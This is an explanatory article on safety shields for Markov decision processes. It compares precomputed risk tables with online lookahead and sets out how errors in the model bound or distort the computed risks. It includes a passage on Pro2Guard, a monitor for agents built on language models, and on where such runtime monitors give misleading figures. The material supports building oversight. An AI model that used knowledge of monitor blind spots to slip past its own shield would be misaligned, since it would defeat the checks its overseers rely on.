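# Precomputed safety shields and online lookahead checking for Markov decision processes

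## What a shield does, and when its risk figures are computed

A shield is a runtime component that checks each action an automated agent is about to take, and blocks or replaces any action whose risk of harm, calculated from a model of the environment, is too high. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a driving system or a program that plays a computer game. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Reward alone does not reliably keep such an agent away from harmful states during or after training. The designer of a shield needs a model of the environment and a description of the states to avoid, but can largely ignore how the agent reaches its decisions.

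Shields first appeared in work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning and required that the agent never enter a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this requirement to allow a small probability of entering one. A probabilistic shield needs the probability that each action will lead to harm. Starting from the same mathematics, the designer can either calculate these probabilities for every state before deployment and store them, or have the shield calculate them at each decision by looking a limited number of steps ahead.

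### The model and its risk figures

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a set of actions available in each state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s,a,s′), regardless of earlier states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions, possibly at random and possibly depending on the history. Once the policy is fixed, every event in the model has a definite probability. The safety requirement defines a set of bad states to avoid, such as collisions.

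For example, a delivery robot at point A can go "long" or "short". If it goes long, it completes the delivery with probability 0.98 and crashes with probability 0.02. If it goes short, it moves to B1, then B2, then B3, with no further choices. From B3, it completes the delivery with probability 0.7 and crashes with probability 0.3. The run ends when the robot delivers or crashes, and the crash is the only bad state.

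Two quantities describe the danger in such a model. The minimal risk V(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s that any policy can achieve. It equals 1 in a bad state. The action risk Q(s,a) is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes a in s and follows the safest policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

In every state that is not bad and still offers a choice of action, V(s) is the smallest action risk. For the robot, we work backwards from B3, where the risk is 0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.3. B1 always leads to B2, and B2 always leads to B3, so both also have a risk of 0.3, as does the action "short" at A.

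| State | Action | Q(s,a) | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A | short | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B1 | continue | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B2 | continue | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B3 | continue | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delivered | none | – | 0 |
| Crashed | none | – | 1 |

For larger models, people do this arithmetic with probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms that compute the probability that an MDP satisfies or violates a stated property. PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers.

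Q is optimistic because it assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action being checked. If the agent later chooses badly, its risk can be much higher than Q. Jansen and colleagues describe a more conservative figure, which assumes the worst choice at every later state. Model checkers can compute that figure too, but a shield based on it may leave the agent with very few permitted actions. In the robot's case the two figures are equal, because the robot has no choices left after A.

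Both V and Q, as defined so far, look ahead without limit. Their bounded versions, V_k and Q_k, count only the bad states that the agent can reach within a horizon of k steps. V_0(s) is 1 in a bad state and 0 everywhere else. For larger k the calculation climbs one step at a time:

Q_k(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

V_k(s) is then the smallest Q_k(s,a) in s, or 1 if s is bad. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines risk this way. Jansen and colleagues argue for a finite horizon partly because the probability of eventual harm over an unlimited run is often one. In a state where every action eventually leads to certain harm, the unlimited-horizon values of V and Q do not distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. Errors in a learned model also accumulate as the horizon grows. However, risk computed over a short horizon can miss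 a danger just beyond it.

### The classical shield, and why it needs no probabilities

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces the requirement "never reach a bad state" without using probabilities. Its designers start from an abstraction, a smaller model that merges or omits details of the real system and records which observations can follow which actions. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it permits everything the real environment can do. They use the abstraction and the safety requirement to build a two-player game. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent's side picks an action, and the agent's side loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. An algorithm then finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent's side can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions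 that are certain to keep the system in that region.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and may neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. After switching the valve, the controller must keep the new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and solving it yields a shield that forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The shield therefore intervenes several seconds before anything visibly goes wrong, which a simple check on the current water level would not do.

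Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this construction has two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the shielded system never violates the requirement as long as the real environment conforms to the abstraction. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. On a fully known MDP, the winning region is the set of states with risk V(s) = 0, and the shield allows the actions with risk Q(s,a) = 0. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both properties for MDPs in which the permitted probability of harm is zero, where the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged.

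Those two guarantees are hard to improve on where zero risk is attainable, but at A it is not. Both of the robot's actions there can end in a crash, so A lies outside the winning region and the classical shield has no action to allow. Labelling both routes "unsafe" would be accurate but would not show that one is fifteen times as dangerous as the other. If the robot could also wait safely at A forever, the classical shield would allow only waiting, and the parcel would never arrive.

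Jansen and colleagues note that randomness makes safety a matter of degree, whereas without it every state is either absolutely safe or absolutely unsafe. In some states every action carries a large risk, but one is still clearly preferable to the rest. They give the example of an autonomous taxi whose probability of colliding with another car must not exceed 0.5%, which they consider a realistic requirement. To enforce such a limit, a shield needs the risk of each action and a cut-off to compare it with.

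### Two threshold rules and a fallback

The relative threshold δ, a number between 0 and 1, compares each action with the safest one in the same state. The rule allows action a in s only if

δ · Q(s,a) ≤ V(s)

A higher δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the minimal risk. When the robot is at A, the shield allows "long" because 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.01 is below V(A) = 0.02, and blocks "short" because 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 is above it. The designer would have to lower δ to about 0.067 for the shield to allow "short".

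The absolute threshold λ ignores the alternatives and allows an action only if

Q(s,a) ≤ λ

With λ = 0.05, "long" again passes at 0.02 and "short" fails at 0.3.

The two rules agree at A but can disagree in other states. Suppose the available actions in some state have risks of 0.30 and 0.40. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 allows both, because neither is much riskier than the safest available action, while the absolute rule with λ = 0.05 rejects both. If the robot can also wait at A with no risk, V(A) drops to 0. The relative rule then blocks "long" for any δ above zero, however small the action's risk, because every positive number exceeds zero. The absolute rule still allows it. Ratios are awkward to use when the lowest available risk is zero or close to it. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version of the relative rule in their experiments.

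The relative rule always leaves at least one action available, because the safest action passes by definition. The absolute rule can reject every action, which halts the system. The usual remedy is a fallback action, which the system takes when the shield rejects the agent's choice. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) falls back to the safest available action whenever no action meets λ, which is equivalent to applying the relative rule with δ = 1 for that decision. A designer may instead prescribe a fixed emergency action, and Rieder and colleagues mention braking and landing as examples.

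Rieder and colleagues also classify states by whether their actions pass an absolute threshold. In a safe state every action passes, in a critical state some pass and some fail, and in a dangerous state none pass. In an unsafe state the violation has already happened. With λ = 0.05, the robot's starting point A is critical, and B1, B2 and B3 are dangerous. The shield can protect the robot only at A, because the other three states each have a single action, which the fallback has to allow.

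### Blocking an action or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield first removes the unacceptable actions, and the agent chooses from the rest. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses first, and the shield substitutes another action if the choice is unacceptable. Post-posed shielding works even when the agent's policy cannot be changed, and the agent does not need to know about the shield. To make the shield interfere less, the agent can submit a ranking of its preferred actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is acceptable.

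The two forms are largely interchangeable, and Heck and colleagues show how to derive each from the other. Their definition also covers agents that choose at random. For such an agent, the shield can check the average risk of the whole distribution over actions. If a robot chooses "long" 95% of the time and "short" 5% of the time, its average risk is 0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.034. Half of that is below V(A), so the relative rule with δ = 0.5 allows this distribution. A shield that instead checks each action after it is drawn would block "short" every time. The same δ can therefore allow rather different behavior, depending on which check an implementation uses.

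When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the substitution. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. The designer cannot assume under either scheme that the trained agent has given up unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In 2022 experiments that support this, Könighofer and colleagues trained a neural-network agent on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielding improved the agent's performance during learning in every case. But an agent that never crashes in training gets little practice at avoiding crashes, and in most experiments the final policies behaved less safely than policies from unshielded training, even when the shield penalized blocked actions.

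### Two times to do the calculation

The designer of a precomputed shield runs a model checker over all relevant states before deployment and stores the risk of each action in each state. At run time, the shield only looks up the entries for the current state. Jansen and colleagues store their shield as such a table. Because the entries are risks rather than yes-or-no verdicts, an operator can change δ while the system runs without repeating the analysis.

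*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a small grid world has to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava. A single command translates the environment into a PRISM model, so the user does not need to write or read the model. The property to compute, Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"], is the minimum probability of ever reaching the lava, the same quantity as V. The computation runs once, before training starts.

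Online lookahead computes risk while the system is running. For each decision, the shield builds a small MDP of what could happen over the next k steps, computes the risk of each available action, and applies the threshold. It does not analyse states that the system never comes near. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues proposed this design in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) because an exhaustive analysis in advance takes a lot of time and memory, and because lookups in a very large database can cause delays. In their example, a service robot enters a corridor and has no decision to make until it reaches the far end, so the shield can analyse the choices there while the robot is still moving along the corridor.

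When a shield's risk figures are computed is a separate choice from how far ahead they look. A precomputed table can hold the unlimited-horizon Q or the bounded Q_k, and Jansen and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps for theirs. Online lookahead normally has to use a bounded horizon because it has little time to compute. For the same MDP, state and k, an exact calculation gives the same Q_k(s,a) whether it is done in advance or at run time. In practice, the designs differ in the size and detail of the model they can handle.

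*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a programme in which a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model. Shields fit into this programme. The MDP is the world model, the bad states and their permitted probability form the specification, the model checker is the verifier, and the shield applies the model checker's results while the system runs.

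An engineer choosing between a precomputed shield and online lookahead can compare how much each must store, how well its model matches the system, and what bound it gives for a whole run. The robot's table has five action risks, but every further moving object multiplies the number of states. The 0.3 at B3 is only as good as the measurements or guesses behind it, and merging states to make a table fit will change the figures again. A customer or regulator is likely to ask for an episode bound ν, an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state at any point in the run. δ and λ each apply to one decision at a time and do not by themselves keep that probability below ν.

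## Building the Markov decision process and bounding its error

Precomputed shields and online lookahead both calculate risk from a model, so their risk figures hold for the real system only as far as the model matches it. To build the model, a designer chooses the variables that matter for safety, merges states that can be treated as one, finds a probability for every transition, and bounds the difference between the resulting risks and the true ones.

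### Choosing variables and merging states

The designer can leave out any variable that does not affect the chance of reaching a bad state. A delivery robot's collision model needs the positions and speeds of the robot and of nearby vehicles, but not the address on the parcel. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that when a model is learned from data, the designer has to estimate only the transition probabilities relevant to the safety requirement.

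Some of the variables record the past. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller must keep each valve setting for three seconds, so the model has to include the time since the last switch as well as the water level. For requirements about the order of events, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues run a small automaton alongside the model. It reads each state as it occurs and enters a final state after a violation. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the original model with a state of the automaton, and the bad states are those in which the automaton is in its final state. This can multiply the number of states by the size of the automaton.

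Even the relevant variables usually produce too many states, so designers merge some of them. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.01 when it moves on a dry floor and 0.10 when it moves on a wet one, and that a slip counts as a bad state. The robot makes 90% of its moves on dry floor. If the designer leaves out the condition of the floor and estimates one slip probability from all the moves, the result is

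0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.10 = 0.019

This average is correct over all the robot's moves, but it overstates the slip risk on dry floor almost twofold and understates it on wet floor about fivefold. A shield with an absolute threshold of λ = 0.05 would therefore allow a move on wet floor, where the true risk is twice the limit. Over ten moves on wet floor, the probability of at least one slip is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while the merged model gives about 0.17.

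The average also depends on where the robot goes. If an agent learns in training that a wet aisle is a shortcut and makes half its moves there, the average rises to 0.055, even though neither floor has changed. Estimates made under one policy can therefore be wrong under another, which is a problem for a shield that supervises an agent whose policy is still changing as it learns.

Merging states also means that the future no longer depends only on the current state. A robot that has just slipped has a probability of about 0.53 of being on wet floor, so if it stays on the same floor, its chance of slipping on the next move is about 0.057, three times the merged figure. Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes*, note that a Markov chain with merged states is rarely still a Markov chain.

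A safer way to merge is to record only that the slip probability lies between 0.01 and 0.10 and compute risk with the upper end, so that the computed risk is never too low. But with λ = 0.05, the shield then also blocks moves on dry floor, where the true risk is a fifth of the limit. The designer can avoid both errors by keeping the floor's condition as a variable, which requires up to twice as many states and a sensor that can detect water.

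Another common method is to cut off large values. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) modelled a road junction by the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the traffic-light controller's current command. Queues have no upper limit, so at first they treated every queue of three or more cars as exactly three. When a longer queue appeared on a road, they raised the cut-off for that road at the next update. By the end of one run, the four cut-offs were 8, 7, 11 and 4. Under this scheme, states that the system visits regularly keep their own entries, while unusual states share entries. This is reasonable for traffic delays but needs more care for safety, because the states just before an accident tend to be unusual.

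### How an error grows with the horizon

A designer who knows roughly how wrong the transition probabilities are can bound the error in the risks. The usual measure of error in the probabilities is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A move on wet floor has a true slip probability of 0.10, but the merged model has 0.019, so the distance is 0.081.

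Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the model's. If the two distributions over next states are at most ε apart for every state and action, then every risk computed from the model over k steps is wrong by at most kε.

The proof climbs one step at a time. At horizon 0 both models give the same risks, because they agree on which states are bad. Now suppose that the risks V_{k−1} are wrong by at most (k−1)ε. The error in the risk of an action splits into two sums over the next states s′:

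Q_k(s,a) − Q̂_k(s,a) = Σ (P(s,a,s′) − P̂(s,a,s′)) · V_{k−1}(s′) + Σ P̂(s,a,s′) · (V_{k−1}(s′) − V̂_{k−1}(s′))

The first sum is the error from using the wrong probabilities for this one step. Because V_{k−1} lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most ε in absolute value. The second sum is an average of errors from the shorter horizon, each at most (k−1)ε, so the two sums together are at most kε. If the risk of every action in a state is wrong by at most kε, the smallest risk is also wrong by at most kε, so the same bound holds for V_k. Jaeger and colleagues split the error in the same way for expected costs, with a looser constant.

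With ε = 0.001, the computed risk over ten steps is off by at most 0.01. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which is useless because a probability can never be off by more than 1. The actual error can be a large fraction of this bound. If the real system has a 0.001 chance of crashing at every step and the model omits this chance, the computed risk over 1,000 steps is zero, while the true risk is about 0.63.

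The designer can use the bound to choose a safety margin. With ε = 0.001, setting the absolute threshold at 0.04 ensures that no allowed action has a true ten-step risk above 0.05. The relative threshold is more sensitive to model error when risks are small. Suppose an action has a risk of 0.04 in the model and the safest action has a risk of 0.02, so the action passes at δ = 0.5. If each value can be off by up to 0.01, the true risks could be 0.05 and 0.01. The shield may then have allowed an action five times as risky as the safest one, when the designer meant to allow at most twice the risk.

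In many models kε is far too pessimistic, because it allows for an error at every step, all in the same direction. The delivery robot's "short" route takes four steps, but the moves from A to B3 are certain, so an error of 0.04 in the crash probability at B3 changes the route's risk by 0.04, not the 0.16 that the general bound allows.

### Estimating probabilities from observations

Some transition probabilities come from physics or a component's specification. Others have to come from data, as when Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts move in Pac-Man. The simplest estimate is the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s.

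Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of such an estimate. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate from n independent observations, then for any margin η

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nη²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability α and solving for the margin gives

η = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, the margin is about ±0.043. Halving the margin requires four times as many observations. In Jansen and colleagues' autonomous taxi example, the collision probability must not exceed 0.5%. A margin of ±0.005 there requires about 74,000 observations of a single action in a single state. The same inequality applies when a shield estimates risk by simulating runs.

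Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because its bound does not depend on how small the probability is. If 1,000 moves produce no slips, it bounds the slip probability below about 0.043, whereas an exact calculation bounds it below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and acknowledges that other statistical methods can give tighter intervals.

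If each transition's interval had a separate 95% guarantee, many of the intervals in a large model could be wrong at once. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide the failure probability α equally among all the transitions, so that the chance of even one interval missing its true value is at most α. The margin grows slowly with the number of transitions, because α enters only through a logarithm. With 10,000 transitions and 1,000 observations of each action in each state, it grows from 0.043 to about 0.080. Collecting that many observations is a bigger difficulty than the wider margin, especially in dangerous states.

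For an action with two outcomes, a margin of 0.043 also bounds the total variation distance. The general bound then allows an error of up to 0.43 in a ten-step risk, which is too large for almost any shield. The inequality also covers only sampling error. A million observations of the merged floor would give a very precise estimate of the average slip probability, 0.019, but the probability on wet floor would still be 0.1.

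### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP keeps the margin as part of the model. In place of a single number, each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability, and any set of probabilities that respects the limits and adds up to 1 is possible. A designer who wants a safe estimate computes the worst-case risk, as if an adversary chose the least favourable probabilities at every step:

Q_k(s,a) = max Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_{k−1}(s′), over all P within the intervals

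V_k(s) is again the smallest of these values in s, or 1 if s is bad. The calculation differs from the ordinary one only in the search for the maximum, which is easy. The adversary assigns every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, up to their upper limits.

Suppose a move can end in a crash (probability 0.01 to 0.10), in a puddle from which the risk is 0.3 (probability 0.2 to 0.4), or safely (probability 0.5 to 0.8). The lower limits add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.09 of this goes to the crash and 0.20 to the puddle, so the risk is 0.10 + 0.40 · 0.3 = 0.22. In the best case, the risk is 0.07. The worst case uses the upper limits for the crash and the puddle and the lower limit for the safe outcome, so the designer needs both ends of the intervals.

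Galesloot and colleagues build their shield in this way from a fixed dataset, for agents that cannot experiment and must learn from recorded behaviour alone. With probability at least 1 − α, the true MDP lies inside all the intervals, and the worst-case figures are then upper limits on the true risks in every state at once. They tested the shield on four benchmarks with an existing algorithm that improves on a recorded policy. In most cases the shield prevented the algorithm from producing an unsafe policy. It also raised average and worst-case performance, particularly when data was scarce.

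For the delivery robot, suppose that the estimated crash probability on the "long" route, based on 1,000 recorded trips, is 0.02. The worst case is 0.063, so an absolute threshold of 0.05 rejects "long", although it accepted the route when the probability was known to be 0.02. "Short" fails too, so the robot has to use its fallback action. About 2,050 trips with the same crash rate would bring the worst case for "long" down to 0.05. Until then, the shield rejects "long" for lack of data, just as it would reject a dangerous route.

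Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show in experiments that shields built on point estimates of the probabilities can violate the safety requirement. Their own shield, which uses worst-case values, met the requirement, and the agent earned more reward as the number of samples grew. They also argue that an earlier shield for interval MDPs, which fixes a set of allowed actions for each state, is sound but too conservative.

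Intervals do not protect against a transition that the designer has left out. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions exist, and give every other transition a probability of exactly zero. If a door is always locked in the model but can in fact open, the probability of its opening stays at zero, however much data is collected about the modelled transitions.

### Gridding continuous systems

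Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so a model of them has infinitely many states. The usual remedy is to divide the range of each variable into intervals and treat each cell of the resulting grid as one state. This merges states on a large scale, with the same difficulties as other merging. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such finite abstractions as typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse.

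*Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A player has to cover a distance of 1 before the time reaches 1. A fast step covers 0.17 and takes 0.05, and a slow step covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, but each figure can vary by up to 0.04 in either direction. At worst, a fast step covers 0.13 and takes 0.09, so eight fast steps always suffice, covering at least 1.04 in at most 0.72. The shield has to guarantee success, as in the classical approach, but it uses only the cell the player is in, so it must allow for the smallest distance and the latest time in that cell.

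The table shows what a fast step is worth after the shield rounds both figures against the player in this way. Each grid covers distances and times from 0 to 1.2.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Distance credited | Time charged | Safe action at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.05 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.02 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Yes |

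With cells of width 0.1 or 0.05, the credited distance reaches 1 only when time runs out. No action at the start therefore counts as safe, even though the game is easy to win. Of the four widths Brorholt tested, 0.02 was the largest that gave a safe action at the start. Narrower cells allow the player more freedom but need more memory, especially with many variables. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

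For each cell and action, the designer also has to find out which cells the system can reach. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of doing this on a model of a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it. The first uses the program JuliaReach to compute a region certain to contain every possible next state. The second simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where it goes.

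On a grid of 3.6 million cells, JuliaReach took 41 hours to produce a shield that is safe by construction. With a coarser time step, it took 24 hours, but the shield left no safe action at the start. Simulation from four points per dimension took 19 minutes. It can miss a reachable cell, so the shield is not guaranteed to be safe, but Brorholt and colleagues found no violation in a million test runs with an agent that acted at random. They found an unsafe run when they used a coarser grid and only two points per dimension.

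Their results for a voltage converter show that using too few sample points can hide the coarseness of a grid. With the widest cells and two sample points per dimension, the method produced a shield in 41 seconds. With three or four points, it found more reachable cells, and the start no longer had a safe action. The start was safe again on finer grids with three or four points, so the wide cells had caused the failure, not the converter. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) has since automated the method in a tool that also compresses the finished table into a decision tree.

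These grids only distinguish possible transitions from impossible ones. To obtain probabilities, Jaeger and colleagues collect the transition distributions of all the points in a cell for each action, and treat them as the range of possibilities. This gives a close relative of an interval MDP. They prove that the true optimal cost always lies between the lowest and highest expected costs computed from this model, and that splitting cells never loosens these bounds. The theorems can also cover risk, because if the only cost is a one-time cost of 1 for reaching a bad state, the expected cost equals the probability of reaching one.

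If the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, a fine enough grid also makes the gap between the limits as small as desired for any fixed number of steps. Jaeger and colleagues only conjecture that this holds for runs of unlimited length. They tested the limits on an earlier version of the distance game by comparing them with costs that a reinforcement-learning program had estimated from simulated runs. Some of the estimated costs lay outside the limits. The two methods disagreed most about which action to take in regions that the simulated runs rarely reached.

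### Learning and revising the model during operation

A designer may have no dataset, or the environment may change after deployment. Pranger and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by updating their traffic model while the traffic lights were running. For each state and action, they kept a weight for every possible next state and divided each weight by the total to get a probability. After each observation, they multiplied these weights by a discount factor below 1 and added 1 to the weight of the next state that occurred.

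In their example, 162 possible next states each start with a weight of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. One observation raises the probability of the observed state from about 0.006 to 0.013. Discounting lets the model follow a changing environment, but the estimates never settle because the total weight falls towards 10 as observations accumulate. The main experiments used a factor of 0.3, for which the total falls towards about 1.4, so a well-visited entry depended almost entirely on the last one or two observations.

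A new shield was computed from the current estimates every 500 seconds of simulated time. When traffic on one road rose to 65% of all arriving cars, the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded lights. They did the same at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki with a blocked highway. However, these shields minimise a weighted sum of queue imbalance and interference, and do not bound the probability of harm.

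*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines learning during operation with a limit on risk. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed and that the designer knows which transitions exist but not how probable they are. The agent starts with no data. After every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates an interval MDP from all the transitions seen so far and uses PRISM to compute a new shield. By default, the shield allows actions whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest available.

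A worst-case shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones. This leaves the agent unprotected on those steps during training. When they restricted the random actions to allowed ones, the agent generally stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes.

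They also compared ways of computing the intervals. Only Hoeffding's inequality gave a guarantee, and it sometimes needed more data than the agent collected. Their default method treats an initial guess at the interval as if it were based on up to ten earlier observations. Starting from an interval of nearly 0 to 1, two slips in 100 moves give a range of about 0.018 to 0.109, while Hoeffding's inequality for a single transition gives 0 to 0.156. After 1,000 moves, the default interval is only 0.01 wide. If an event's true probability is 0.3, sampling variation is larger than that, so the interval would miss the true value more often than not.

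The results, averaged over 100 repetitions, were mixed. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe under the final policy of an unshielded agent, compared with about 4% under that of the adaptively shielded agent. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe with the adaptive shield, above the 5% that it tries to enforce at each decision. The shield mostly had to use its fallback rule in this task. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so the intervals along that route were narrow and the route looked safer than better ones with little data. An optimistic shield, which uses the favourable end of each interval, allows more exploration and did better on this task.

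More frequent updates did not reliably help. With a new shield every 250 episodes, the aircraft figure rose to 12.9%. In the gravity environment, the unsafe episodes disappeared, but the agent's average reward fell from 8.27 to −2.32. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps in the gravity environment cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. The longer horizon covers more real danger, but it also gives worst-case errors more steps to add up.

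Pro2Guard, a 2025 system for agents built on large language models, learns a Markov chain of the agent's own behaviour. A Markov chain has states and transition probabilities but, unlike a Markov decision process, no actions. It can be used to compute the probability that the agent will reach a bad state if it carries on as before, but not V(s) or Q(s,a), so the chain by itself does not show whether a safer action is available or which one it is. A new prompt, tool or version of the language model changes the agent's behaviour and can make the chain out of date. Any such chain must also reduce a long conversation and the state of a computer to a short description. If the description records that the agent is about to delete a file, but not whether a backup exists, both cases get the same risk figure, just as the wet and dry floors did.

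### The same model in the two designs

Online lookahead starts from the concrete state the system has just observed. If ten yes-or-no details affect the risk, including them all can make a precomputed table 1,024 times as large. A lookahead shield reads their current values and needs to consider only the changes that could occur within k steps. It can also use narrow cells just around the system's current position, whereas a table would need them everywhere, and it can apply a revised estimate at the next decision without recomputing the whole table.

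This advantage shrinks as the lookahead gets longer. A robot may detect that the floor beneath it is wet, but unless it can also sense the far end of the aisle, the model needs a probability that the floor there is wet. The finer local model also has more transitions to estimate, with fewer observations of each.

Wrong probabilities harm precomputed and lookahead shields equally. The kε bound applies whether the risk is calculated in advance or online, and so does the problem of an interval that excludes the true probability. If the designer has only the merged slip probability of 0.019, a lookahead shield with a perfect water sensor will compute the same risk for the next move as the precomputed table does, and with λ = 0.05 it will let the robot move across the wet floor.

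## Computing the shield in advance

Once the model is finished, precomputing a shield requires the risk of every action in every state. The usual way to compute these risks is value iteration, which applies the recursion for V_k and Q_k in rounds, working backwards from the bad states.

1. Set V_0 to 1 in every bad state and to 0 everywhere else.
2. Calculate Q_1 for every state and action from V_0, and take the smallest Q_1 in each state as V_1. Bad states keep the value 1.
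3. Repeat the second step, each time using the values from the round before, until k rounds are complete or the values stop changing.
4. Store the last round's Q for every state and action, and compare each entry with the threshold.

Each round passes once over all the transitions in the model, so the work is proportional to k times the number of transitions. Each round uses only the previous round's values, so the program can discard older ones.

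### The robot, round by round

In the delivery robot's model, the crash has the value 1 and the delivery has the value 0 in every round. The other values change as follows.

| k | V_k(B3) | V_k(B2) | V_k(B1) | Q_k(A, long) | Q_k(A, short) | V_k(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
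| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The risk of 0.3 moves back by one state per round and reaches the decision at A only in the fourth. With a horizon of three steps, "short" therefore has a computed risk of 0. The absolute rule with λ = 0.05 then allows both routes. The relative rule does worse because the minimal risk at A is 0, so any δ above zero blocks "long" and forces the robot onto the route that is fifteen times as dangerous. With one more round, both rules again allow only "long".

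*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, built on the model checker Storm, that automates these steps. The user supplies a model, a threshold and a property such as "no crash within the next 14 steps", and the tool lists the allowed actions in each state with the probability of staying safe after each one, which is 1 − Q_k. Its relative rule compares these safety probabilities instead of the risks. With a factor of 0.9, it blocks an action whose safety probability is below 0.9 times the best available. At A, with a four-step horizon, the cut-off is 0.9 · 0.98 = 0.882, so "long" passes at 0.98 and "short" fails at 0.70. With a three-step horizon both pass, because under this rule a minimal risk of zero does not rule out every other action. But the rule hardly distinguishes between small risks. For example, an action with a risk of 0.05 passes even if another has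 a risk of 0.001.

### When to stop

The robot's values stop changing after four rounds because no run lasts longer than four steps, so V_4 is also the unlimited-horizon V. In a model with loops, the values can keep rising towards a limit without reaching it. Suppose that at each step a machine breaks down with probability 0.001, finishes its job with probability 0.01 and otherwise carries on. Its long-run risk is 0.001/0.011, or about 0.091. A program that stops once a round changes the value by less than 0.0001 will stop after about 210 rounds and report 0.082. The remaining error is about 90 times as large as the last change. Because the values rise from zero, the error always makes the system look safer than it is.

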